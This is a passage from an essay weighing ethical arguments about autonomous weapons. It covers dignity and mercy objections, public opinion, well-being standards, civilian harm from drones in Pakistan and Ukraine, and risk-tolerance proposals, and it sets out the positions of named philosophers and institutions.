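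In later papers Heyns relied more on the claim that autonomous weapons treat people as objects. Maciej Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, quotes him as writing that these weapons reduce their target to "an object that has to be destroyed". According to Amanda Sharkey (2018), a British researcher on robot ethics, Heyns also thought that when a state kills with such weapons, the people in whose name it kills lose some of their dignity, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision.

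Zając replies that soldiers attack their enemies as threats, not as objects, and that a drone that obeys the law does the same. War often makes it impossible to acknowledge anything else about a person until he surrenders or is wounded. This describes a firefight well but fits the man on the track less closely, since he threatens nobody at that moment. However, a human sniper could lawfully shoot him too, and might also see little more than a uniform and a rifle.

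Peter Asaro made a more legal argument in 2012. Sharkey's summary of it suggests these steps:

1. The rules of war need interpretation. To decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, for example, someone has to judge whether he meant to help one side by harming the other.
2. Justice requires whoever applies such rules to consider the evidence, weigh other interpretations and reach an informed opinion, which only a human being can do.
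3. A killing without this process is arbitrary, even if the target turns out to be lawful.
4. So armies may not delegate decisions to kill to an automated system.

Zając objects that a process which reliably picks lawful targets can't be arbitrary, because it must be responding to the facts that make them lawful. This doesn't quite answer Asaro. If a court convicted people with an accurate computer program and no judge looked at the evidence, its verdicts wouldn't be random, but a defendant could still complain that nobody had considered his case. Asaro's argument is harder to apply to soldiers, who don't owe each other a hearing. A sniper who recognises an enemy uniform may fire at once. The argument has much more force in a village where fighters wear ordinary clothes and somebody has to work out who they are.

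### The Red Cross and the popes

The Red Cross combines dignity with other arguments. When it called for new rules in 2021, it gave two reasons for excluding people as targets: ethical considerations about safeguarding humanity, and the need to protect civilians and soldiers who are hors de combat. In a 2018 paper on ethics, it had argued that how people decide to kill matters as well as the result, and that human agency and responsibility are at stake along with dignity.

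Pope Leo XIV puts more weight on responsibility. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he complained that political and military leaders increasingly shirk responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines, and called this a betrayal of the humanist principles that protect civilisation. His predecessor, Francis, told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. A commander who accepted full responsibility for drones that choose whom to kill would answer part of Leo's complaint, but Francis would still object to her using them.

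### Sparrow on respect for the enemy

Sparrow avoids the word "dignity" and writes about respect. He starts from a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that people must maintain a relationship between persons even with those they are trying to kill. The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever a soldier deliberately does to an enemy must be aimed at him as a person.
2. This requires someone to acknowledge the facts that make him a legitimate target, such as that he is fighting and hasn't surrendered.
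3. When an autonomous weapon chooses the target, nobody does this.
4. So the attack is disrespectful, even if the weapon never chooses wrongly.

Sparrow doubts the third step of his own argument, because the weapon may be only a tool. If it is, the officer who launches it has the required relationship with the people she intends to kill, as an officer who fires a cruise missile does.

Sparrow therefore adds a second argument, that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on what people regard as respectful. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, although the dead man feels nothing, because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Which acts count as mutilation is partly up to each society. He thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect. If so, it does express disrespect, and states have good reason to ban it.

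Skerker and colleagues object that the weapons usually regarded as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, whereas an autonomous weapon need not. The example of the corpse answers this well. A greater weakness is that Sparrow's argument relies on conventions, which change. He admits that this reliance makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", and that public revulsion at artillery and submarines faded as they became familiar. He suspects that outrage at killer robots will grow instead, but gives only a brief psychological reason.

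The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds a puzzle about weapons that can attack with or without an operator's approval. If such a drone kills the man on the track, observers cannot tell whether an operator approved the attack, so they cannot tell whether it violated his dignity. This is awkward for the objection, but people can wrong someone without anyone noticing, for example by secretly reading his letters. The puzzle is more of a problem for Sparrow's appeal to convention, because a shared rule about respect is hard to maintain if nobody can see when an army breaks it.

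### Shells, mines and an indifferent sniper

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) compares a drone that picks one enemy soldier rather than two others nearby with a mortar crew that fires at enemy positions and kills whoever is near the blast. In both cases, a person decided to attack enemy soldiers in that place, and one of them died because he was unlucky. If the mortar didn't violate its victim's dignity, Leveringhaus sees no reason to think the drone did.

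Critics of autonomous weapons can reply that these weapons select who dies, whereas a mortar shell doesn't. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* suggests that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it also seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. This captures the feeling well, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A smoke alarm is a mere means, and nobody feels demeaned when one makes them leave a hotel. The objection has to be about killing in particular, but a mortar shell also kills, and it processes even less information about its victims than an autonomous weapon does.

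Landmines are a better comparison for the critics, because many people find it vile to leave behind a weapon that kills whoever steps on it. Heyns thought states banned mines partly because machines lack morality and mortality. But the 1997 treaty also had a more obvious purpose: to stop mines from killing and maiming civilians for decades after a war. It permits a device that a soldier watches and sets off himself. That exception fits Heyns's view, since a human decides on each explosion, but it also fits the simpler aim of protecting passers-by.

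A sniper who feels nothing could kill the man in the drone's place. He sees the man's face clearly through his sight, shoots him and goes back to thinking about lunch. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch has argued that anyone who takes a life must truly understand its value and what its loss means. If that understanding requires actual reflection, the sniper violates the man's dignity. Many of the NATO pilots who bombed Serbian forces from 15,000 feet in 1999 without seeing them would probably have violated their targets' dignity too. Leveringhaus finds it hard to imagine that the value of human life was at the forefront of these pilots' minds.

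Critics can reply, as they do about the indifferent conscript, that the ability to reflect is enough. But it is unclear what the man on the track gains from an ability that nobody uses. Most plausibly, he gains a small chance of survival, because the sniper might have looked at him and changed his mind.

### Declining to kill at the last moment

Leveringhaus has a separate argument based on this chance:

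1. A human soldier can decline to carry out an order to kill, even at the last moment.
2. An autonomous weapon that has selected a person will attack.
3. So replacing the soldier with the weapon removes the possibility of revising the decision to kill.
4. This is a real loss, so armies need a very good reason to accept it.

Engineers can build some restraint into a weapon, so the second premise should be only that the weapon won't hold its fire when the reason to do so is one nobody foresaw.

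Leveringhaus thinks that killing an enemy soldier can be permissible and still be the worse choice, as it was for Orwell when he saw the half-dressed man. He doesn't claim that enemy soldiers have a right to be spared, which makes his argument easier to defend than Heyns's. It is also easier to outweigh, since he accepts that a large enough reduction in casualties could justify losing the chance that a soldier will choose not to shoot.

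Mercy is also not always admirable. Misselhorn discusses Leveringhaus's example of a bank robber holding a hostage. If shooting the robber is the only way to free the hostage, someone who lets him escape out of pity may be failing the hostage. Leveringhaus treats this as a case of defending another person, where pity for the attacker is out of place. Many attacks in war resemble this case, but killing the man on the track does not.

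Zając regards the loss of mercy as the only dignity argument that doesn't reduce to another objection, but he thinks it is weak. His main example is Ulysses S. Grant, the Union commander in the American Civil War, who saw Confederate troops crowding across a bridge as they abandoned Richmond. Grant held back his artillery because he "had not the heart" to fire on beaten men, and because he expected to capture them soon. He then spent a week fighting the same troops and worrying that they would escape and become guerrillas. Zając concludes that it is probably bad on average for low-ranking soldiers on the just side to spare enemies who are still fighting, because their own comrades bear the risk.

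One general's story can't establish an average, and many soldiers don't fight on the just side. Zając makes exceptions for children and for people forced to fight by threats against their families. He adds that an army could use robots to capture or wound such people, since it wouldn't be risking its own soldiers' lives. That would be more merciful than what the man on the track can expect from a sniper, but the army would have to choose it in advance.

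Someone could argue that the man on the track has a right to face an enemy who is able to spare him. People normally have no right to mercy, but they can have a right to the chance of it. Under international human rights law, for example, a prisoner sentenced to death has the right to seek a pardon, although he has no right to receive one. However, soldiers under an artillery barrage never have a chance of mercy, and few people believe that every barrage violates their rights.

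The odds of survival also aren't the only thing that matters. Suppose an engineer made the drone spare one lawful target in fifty at random. The man might then have a better chance than he would with a human sniper, but nobody would call this mercy. Critics want there to be a person who can respond to him, and sparing him at random doesn't provide that.

### Whether the word "dignity" adds anything

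In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that the word "dignity" is popular because its meaning is open. It entered the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and opponents who agree on little else can accept it. He ties dignity to a short list of basic rights that belong to individuals, including the rights not to be severely humiliated, to have a minimum of freedom and relief from suffering, and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends.

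On this view, the method of killing adds no separate violation. If an attack is wrong because it kills a civilian, calling it an offence against dignity only repeats that it is wrong. If it breaches none of these rights, the charge expresses only disgust. Birnbacher thinks civilians living under unpredictable weapons might suffer dread so severe that it violates their dignity, as torture does. But piloted drones can cause such dread too.

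Birnbacher leaves soldiers out of his argument about dignity because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Zając agrees with his conclusion but points out that this reasoning is hasty. Armies can wrong enemy soldiers by killing them treacherously or with needless pain, so it makes sense to ask whether killing them by machine also wrongs them.

Sharkey wants a ban and believes that autonomous weapons offend dignity, yet she thinks the idea of dignity is too unclear to justify a ban on its own. Some people believe that all killing in war violates dignity, others that only weapons causing extreme suffering do, and others that killing by algorithm is uniquely degrading. When the president of KAIST, a South Korean university, promised to avoid research "counter to human dignity", he might have been ruling out all military research or only a small part of it. Ariadna Pop makes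 a similar complaint in a post on the Red Cross's blog, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Leonard Kahn points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that opponents have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons and no other weapons have, and that always conflicts with dignity.

Defenders of the dignity argument have two good replies. The first is that a vague word can still clearly apply in some cases. Lawyers disagree about what makes a punishment "cruel", but nobody doubts that boiling someone alive is cruel. The second is that killing with autonomous weapons can be wrong even if other ways of killing are wrong for the same reason. Leveringhaus, who rejects the dignity argument, suggests that the debate could be a reason to examine accepted ways of killing more closely.

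Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, defend the dignity argument on different grounds. They think that stressing the danger to civilians implies that hunting soldiers with these weapons is fine as long as civilians are safe, and that better technology could answer this objection. Sharkey is more convinced by machines' inability to tell civilians from fighters, an objection Rosert and Sauer expect to weaken. They are probably right that it will, since target recognition keeps improving. But the dignity argument could survive better technology and still be mistaken, and the examples of artillery and the indifferent sniper count against it.

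### If the machine kills fewer civilians

Suppose an army must clear a town. Its soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake and spare three lawful targets out of pity. Its autonomous drones would kill four civilians and spare no lawful targets. Leveringhaus could accept the drones, because saving six civilians may justify losing the possibility of mercy. Anyone who accepts Heyns's premises must reject the drones, even if they would kill no civilians.

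That is hard to justify to the six people who would die as a result. Critics can answer that some methods are wrong whatever they achieve, as most people believe about torture. But torture does something terrible to its victim, whereas the drone kills the man on the track no more painfully than a sniper would. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that precise weapons might even be better for dignity if they replaced a slow death from wounds with an immediate one.

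One natural step is to ask the townspeople which method they prefer. Some writers have defended American drone strikes in Pakistan by claiming that civilians there preferred them to ground operations by the Pakistani army. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two ways of being endangered haven't really consented to either. He is right that their preference doesn't make the attack just. But if the attack will happen anyway, their preference is a strong reason to use the method they chose.

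Elke Schwarz's worry about a more violent future also applies to the question of dignity. *Crimes of Dispassion*, which she wrote with Neil Renic, draws on older warnings that more mechanical and dispassionate killing leads to more violence. This is a claim about consequences, so it needs evidence about how armies use autonomous weapons.

### People, tanks and missiles

Few of these arguments apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because missiles have no people inside them.

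A tank is a harder case because it usually has three or four people inside. Heyns's premise that a human must take responsibility for each life lost applies to them as much as to infantry. The objection that the weapon treats people as objects is weaker, because the software looks for a tank and never classifies the crew. Asaro's concern about interpreting evidence mostly doesn't apply, since people driving an enemy tank into battle are almost always lawful targets. Mercy matters less often, because a human gunner can't see the faces inside a closed tank either, but it matters a great deal once the crew start to climb out.

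This gives the Red Cross's distinction between people and objects some ethical as well as engineering support, although it doesn't remove every danger. Leveringhaus expects armies to build weapons that hunt tanks, radars and submarines, because these are easier to identify than fighters. He worries more about accidents, such as an autonomous submarine mistaking a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. The three people killed in Zaporizhzhia when a drone missed a petrol station were also not its targets. Heyns wrote that in attacks the right to dignity mainly protects the people targeted, so his argument is of little help to people killed by accident, whose families have a stronger complaint about recklessness than about dignity.

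### What the public thinks

Sparrow's argument from convention depends on public opinion, and so does a legal argument based on the Martens Clause. The clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899, protects people in cases the treaties don't cover by appealing to humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can prohibit a weapon.

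Simple polls show widespread opposition. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 26% favoured them. In a 2018 Ipsos poll across 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% were opposed and 22% were in favour. Among the opponents, 66% said that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% were worried about accountability.

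Experiments suggest that much of this opposition is conditional. In 2016, Michael Horowitz published two survey experiments on Americans. Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. These respondents can't have been treating dignity as an absolute barrier, because the worth of an enemy soldier doesn't depend on what a third country is building.

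Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested accuracy more directly in an experiment with a large American sample, published in *Security Studies* in 2024. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. Many people who tell pollsters that machines should never kill may therefore mean partly that they expect machines to kill the wrong people. Others may object however accurate the weapon is, and an average effect can hide their views.

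These results weaken Sparrow's argument, because a convention against killing by machine should not depend so much on error rates. They don't refute Heyns or Asaro, who could be right even if nobody agreed with them. Leveringhaus warns that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics, and the same is true of a lack of disgust. Most of this evidence comes from people who are unlikely to be targets. If shared attitudes help to determine what counts as a disrespectful way to kill a soldier, the opinions of conscripts in Ukraine and Russia should count at least as much as those of American survey respondents.

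## Weighing the well-being of everyone affected

Besides dignity, people who live near the fighting want to stay alive, keep their homes and sleep at night. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has proposed judging all autonomous systems by their effect on these parts of well-being. The first edition of its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) says developers should treat increased human well-being as "a primary success criterion". An earlier draft, from 2016, had a chapter on autonomous weapons, but IEEE left it out of the first edition, citing timing. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves how a weapon could meet the criterion.

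### A well-being test for a drone that hunts tanks

IEEE turned the idea into a standard, IEEE 7010, in 2020. It defines well-being as the lasting physical, mental and social flourishing of individuals and communities, and covers twelve areas of life, such as health, work, community and the environment. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, describe how an organisation applies it in their paper *IEEE 7010*. The organisation lists everyone its system might affect and talks to them. It chooses indicators of their well-being, measures these before and after people start using the system, and compares the results with those of similar people elsewhere. Then it improves the system and repeats the process. The standard is voluntary, and there were no examples of its use when the paper was written.

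Suppose a company applied this method to a drone that hunts tanks around a town. The people affected include the townspeople, the soldiers who launch the drone and the enemy crews, whom the company could hardly consult. If the company counts the crews' lives like everyone else's, the drone may fail the test because destroying tanks kills their crews. Leaving them out would mean making the most important moral decision before collecting any data. Schiff and colleagues describe a dashboard that displays the indicators, but they give no rule for how much one person's loss should count against another's gain.

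A case study from the European Defence Agency has the same gap. For a drone that can act as an autonomous weapon, it lists operators and commanders as "customers" and nearby civilians as neutral "subjects". The list may remind designers that civilians are there, but it doesn't say how much risk to them is acceptable for the sake of a customer. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, a white paper on defence from the engineers' body IEEE, concentrates on legal requirements and human responsibility instead of well-being.

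A few weapons pass even the simplest version of the test. A gun that shoots down a missile heading for a block of flats saves lives and kills nobody, provided the debris doesn't hit anyone.

### Whose welfare counts

The simplest rule is to add up everyone's welfare and choose the option with the largest total. Suppose 30 invading soldiers are about to kill ten villagers, and a drone can stop them only by killing all 30. If we only count lives, it is better to let the villagers die. Hardly anyone accepts this, even if they think the soldiers' deaths are terrible.

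Just war theory, the tradition about when war and killing in war are justified, avoids this result by discounting harm to people who are *liable* to attack. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, explain that someone is liable only if they have forfeited the right not to be killed. The invaders have forfeited it and the villagers haven't, so the deaths of the 30 invaders don't outweigh those of the ten villagers.

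Philosophers disagree about who is liable to be killed in war. On the traditional view, every combatant on both sides is. Revisionists such as Jeff McMahan think it depends on whether the threat a soldier poses is unjust, so soldiers who defend their country against an invasion are not liable. If the revisionists are right, defenders may wrong no one when they use a drone to kill invading soldiers, while invaders who use the same drone may wrong every soldier they kill. The drone's makers could not discover this difference by testing it, because it depends on whether the soldiers killed pose an unjust threat.

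Enemy soldiers' welfare matters even if they are liable to attack, so an army that can stop a tank by wrecking its engine has a reason not to kill the crew. Erich Riesen argues in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) that autonomous weapons would make such restraint easier. He reasons that armies should use non-lethal means when these don't put their own soldiers in unnecessary danger, and that robots, as Arkin also argued, don't need to protect themselves. Riesen cites the engineer John Canning, who hoped to build a "dream machine" that would target weapons instead of the people holding them. A civilian who carried a gun for protection would then be disarmed rather than killed.

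The idea is attractive, but an exploding drone can't destroy a rifle without hurting the person holding it. The argument supports developing a different kind of weapon more than it supports the current ones.

### Civilians who live under drones

The best-known study of a population under armed drones is *Living Under Drones*, which law clinics at Stanford and New York University published in 2012. Their researchers conducted more than 130 interviews about American strikes in north-west Pakistan, including interviews with 69 people who had survived or witnessed strikes, lived under surveillance or had relatives among the victims. Many described constant fear, because drones circled day and night and nobody knew whom they would hit next. Some kept their children home from school or stayed away from funerals. Others hesitated to help the wounded in case a second missile followed.

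The interviewees were not a random sample, and a legal group that represents victims of the strikes helped find them, so the study can't show how common such fear was. It does show a kind of harm that death counts leave out. Simpson and Müller cite the study when they acknowledge that autonomous weapons might cause so much psychological damage that using them would be disproportionate.

The evidence from Ukraine includes better numbers. United Nations monitors there count only the civilian casualties they can verify. The figures for short-range drones come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) and from Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026):

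| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured by short-range drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 |
| January to June 2025 | 218 | 1,511 |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 |

Other weapons do more harm overall than short-range drones. In October 2026 long-range missiles and drones caused 55% of civilian casualties and short-range drones caused 19%, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). The monitors have no access to Russia or to occupied territory, so they could not verify most of the casualties that Russian authorities report there.

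In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had been deliberately targeting civilians with drones in Kherson province since July 2024, and that these killings were crimes against humanity. The attacks had killed nearly 150 people by then, according to UN Geneva (2025). The commission drew on more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews, according to the Kyiv Independent. By October it was describing attacks across an area more than 300 kilometres long, according to UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025). Local authorities put the toll at over 200 dead and 2,000 injured, the Saudi Gazette reports. Russia denies targeting civilians. The commission also investigated alleged Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians but lacked the information to corroborate them, according to *Russia's drone attacks in Ukraine constitute 'crimes against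 humanity'*.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns piloted drones. American crews flew the aircraft over Pakistan by remote control, and according to Bluewin's *UN* (2026), people wearing video goggles steer the short-range drones behind the 2026 increase. The pilots who hunted civilians in Kherson could see their victims. The Ukrainian figures therefore can't show that autonomous weapons make more mistakes than people do, and someone who shares Arkin's view of soldiers might even cite them in favor of such weapons.

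Precise weapons can put a population in more danger when they become cheap, because a drone that costs a few hundred dollars makes it worthwhile to chase a single car, which few armies would do with a missile. Autonomy could make this worse if an army wanted to terrorise people, since the army would no longer need a pilot for each attack and its enemy could not stop the drones by jamming their radio links.

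Much of the harm doesn't appear in casualty figures, so IEEE's long list of areas of life is useful here. Bluewin reports that farmers in one district now harvest three to five hectares a day instead of 30 because they fear the drones. Danielle Bell, head of the UN monitoring mission, said that drones had made many areas near the front "effectively uninhabitable", and that in some places it was too dangerous to provide emergency medical care. The harm also falls unevenly. People aged 60 and over make up a quarter of Ukraine's population but more than 45% of the civilians killed in frontline areas in 2025, largely because many of those who stay behind are old.

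Nobody seems to have measured whether people fear autonomous drones more than piloted ones. Simpson and Müller accept that many people might prefer a higher risk of death at human hands to a lower one from a robot, but they expect this aversion to fade with familiarity, as reluctance to use self-checkout machines did. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people get used to checkout machines by using them safely, while people in Pakistan reportedly remained terrified of drones after living with them for years. Fear probably depends more on what a weapon attacks than on who controls it. If villagers had good reason to believe that an autonomous drone attacked only tanks, they might fear it less than a piloted drone that could attack anyone.

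### One's own soldiers and operators

The philosopher Bradley Strawser, one of the three who devised the right-reasons argument, is also the best-known defender of piloted drones. In 2010 he proposed the *principle of unnecessary risk*, roughly that a state should not expose its soldiers to avoidable lethal risk. On this principle, an army that is acting justly has a duty to send a drone if it can do the job about as well as a crewed aircraft. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones are one more step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

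In *Killing from a Safe Distance*, Olsthoorn asks whether a willingness to take risks is part of being a soldier. Even if it is, a commander can't justify sending someone into danger merely to give her a chance to be brave. The main limit of the principle against unnecessary risk is that it applies only to just actions. It gives an aggressor no reason to use drones, since the aggressor's soldiers would be safest if they withdrew.

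Strawser doesn't extend the principle to autonomous weapons, because he thinks the objections to them are strong enough to override it. The principle may also give little reason to replace a pilot in Nevada, who is already very safe. But pilots of small drones in Ukraine usually work within a few kilometres of the front, where each army hunts the other's pilots. A drone that needed no pilot after launch could save some of their lives.

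Riesen thinks Strawser should also count psychological and moral risk. Depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt harm soldiers even if nobody shoots at them, so using fewer operators would mean fewer people harmed. He assumes an autonomous weapon that follows the laws of war about as well as a piloted drone does on average.

Research on operators suggests that this harm is real but not unusually common. In 2014 Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported on a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, of whom 4.3% met the symptom criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. A year earlier, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber had compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had mental health problems on record more often, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and previous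 problems. Both studies may underestimate distress, because pilots who admit to it can lose permission to fly. Both also cover only people who control drones remotely, and there don't seem to be comparable studies of people who launch autonomous weapons.

Riesen claims that armies have no other feasible way to reduce these risks as much. That seems doubtful, since they could shorten shifts, hire more crews or offer better counselling. His point about moral risk is more original. He compares a commander who decides alone on a strike that kills three civilians with a panel of eleven people who vote on it. If the strike is wrong, he thinks it is better for the eleven to share the guilt, because the harm of guilt grows faster than the guilt itself. Suppose the harm equals the square of a person's guilt. One person with ten units of guilt then suffers a harm of 100, while ten people with one unit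 each suffer a total of 10. Autonomous weapons would likewise spread guilt among designers, testers and regulators.

The drawback is that people who expect only a small share of the blame may take less care. Riesen accepts this about drone pilots but says it can't affect how a machine behaves. But it can affect the people who build, test and launch the machine, and their carelessness would kill civilians too.

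Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a person who uses lethal force ought to suffer psychologically for it. Heller (2023) reports and disputes this view in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Distress may show that an operator understands what she has done, but it doesn't help anyone she has killed. If an autonomous weapon is no more dangerous to civilians than the alternative, sparing operators that distress is a good reason to use it. That reason is much too weak to justify extra civilian deaths.

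### A tolerable level of risk

If no weapon is perfect, someone has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. Simpson and Müller propose setting a "tolerance level" for autonomous weapons, as governments do for bridges and medicines. A bridge must carry a certain load and survive earthquakes up to a certain strength, but it doesn't have to be indestructible. If a once-in-300-years flood washes it away, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Regulators have to judge a medicine by its effects on many patients. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, a single patient's hallucinations don't show whether it meets the standard.

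An obvious difference is that people choose to cross bridges and take pills, whereas civilians don't choose to have an enemy's drones overhead. Simpson and Müller take this seriously, because they reject the idea that saving more lives in total is always enough. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, to which they add two policies of their own. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. A government can choose among four policies:

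| Policy | Effect on individual risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | Risk falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but rises to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | Risk disappears for 10 million people and falls to 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E but seems unfair, because it makes a million people five times as likely to die to protect the others. Policy G is unequal too, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Policy H would be fairer than G, though it isn't always available.

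Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble G, in that the army's own soldiers no longer risk their lives and civilians on the other side face a smaller risk than they would from human troops. They therefore require that the weapons put those civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technically feasible. Weapons that meet both conditions may still kill some civilians without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller conclude that governments should regulate the weapons rather than ban them, though they accept that other objections might make using the weapons wrong.

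The proposal is a large improvement on a plain sum of welfare, because it requires the army to be able to justify the risk to each person who bears it. But this is hard to check. Suppose human troops would expose each of a town's 10,000 civilians to a 2 in 1,000 chance of death, so that about 20 would die. Using drones instead would lower the risk to 1 in 1,000 for 9,000 of them but raise it to 6 in 1,000 for the other 1,000, who are farmers whose tractors look like armoured vehicles. About 15 people would die instead of 20, but for the farmers this is policy F. An army would need to test separately how its weapon treats the people the weapon is most likely to mistake for soldiers, and the army may not know in advance who they are.

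Regulators also know much more about bridges and medicines than about autonomous weapons. Unlike the river under a bridge, an enemy will change its camouflage as soon as it learns how a drone identifies targets, and the drone's error rate will change too. Drug companies test medicines on volunteers, but armies can't test weapons that way, and simulated bystanders are a poor substitute for real ones. Perhaps most seriously, the government that licenses a medicine usually answers to the people who take it, whereas the government that licenses a drone answers mainly to the people the drone protects. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold states to account, but the Geneva talks suggest that this will be difficult.

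As with Arkin's argument, the choice of baseline matters. An autonomous weapon may put civilians at less risk than human troops would and still be worse for them than a piloted drone or no attack at all.

### Half the error rate and five times the deaths

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks in a year and wrongly kill one person in 1% of them. An autonomous weapon makes this mistake only half as often, but because it is cheap and puts no soldier at risk, the army uses it ten times as much:

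Soldiers: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 wrongful deaths

Autonomous weapon: 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 wrongful deaths

An autonomous weapon that halves the error rate still causes five times as many wrongful deaths if the army uses it ten times as often as the weapon it replaces. It reduces the total only if the army uses it less than twice as often.

These numbers are invented, but a tenfold increase is plausible. Ukraine's defence ministry reported a tenfold increase in successful AI-guided strikes over roughly the first eight months of 2026, although people chose those targets and many of the strikes probably replaced ones that a pilot would have flown.

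Much depends on what the extra attacks replace. If the army would otherwise have fired 9,000 artillery barrages, each with a 2% chance of wrongly killing someone, those barrages would have caused 180 wrongful deaths. Adding the soldiers' ten makes 190, so the drones' 50 would be a great improvement. The extra attacks might also end the war sooner. But if the army would not otherwise have made these attacks, they cause 45 additional wrongful deaths, and the army has to show that what the attacks achieved was worth those deaths.

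Simpson and Müller's first condition would catch this problem, because it concerns a civilian's total risk from a force's operations, not the risk per attack. In a town of 100,000 people, that risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, so the condition would not allow the army to use the weapon that often. A regulator can't measure the total risk by testing a weapon before it enters service, because the total depends on how often commanders later use the weapon. A licence would need to limit the number of attacks or require a review when that number grows. Even if a manufacturer truthfully advertises half the human error rate, that figure alone is of little use in estimating how many people will die.

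### Whether safer war means more war

The same reasoning applies to whole wars. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but led to more than twice as many wars, more civilians would die overall. Critics worry that governments will fight more readily when fewer of their own soldiers die. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whom Riesen quotes, expect military operations that escape democratic control to become more likely. Simpson and Müller call this objection "serious", and add that soldiers who might have refused to fight an unjust war lose their influence if the army no longer needs them.

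Riesen first replies that the objection applies equally to piloted drones, so anyone who accepts those should accept autonomous weapons too. This works against Strawser, but someone else could conclude that piloted drones are also a problem. His second reply is that the objection applies to anything that makes fighting safer, including body armour, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be different. He is right that this is an empirical question, but the same uncertainty affects his own case, because an army that fights more wars may expose more of its soldiers to danger.

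The limited evidence is mixed. Russia's mobilisation in September 2022 led hundreds of thousands of people to leave the country, a loss that a government with enough machines could avoid. Machines can also make a crisis easier to end. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the downing of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found a similar pattern in war games, where national security professionals retaliated less strongly for the loss of a drone than for that of a crewed aircraft. These cases all involve remotely piloted drones or ordinary troops rather than autonomous weapons, and a war game can't reproduce the pressure of a real crisis.

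Greater willingness to fight isn't always bad. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue that remotely controlled vehicles could make states readier to stop atrocities abroad. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States was very reluctant to send troops to Rwanda, where extremists murdered hundreds of thousands of people in 1994. Sending machines instead might have made intervention politically easier. But the machines would have had to tell killers from victims in places where both were civilians.

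Autonomy may not greatly affect the decision to go to war for a country that already has many piloted drones, since its pilots are mostly safe. It could affect that decision more for a government or armed group that has money but can't find enough people to pilot its drones.
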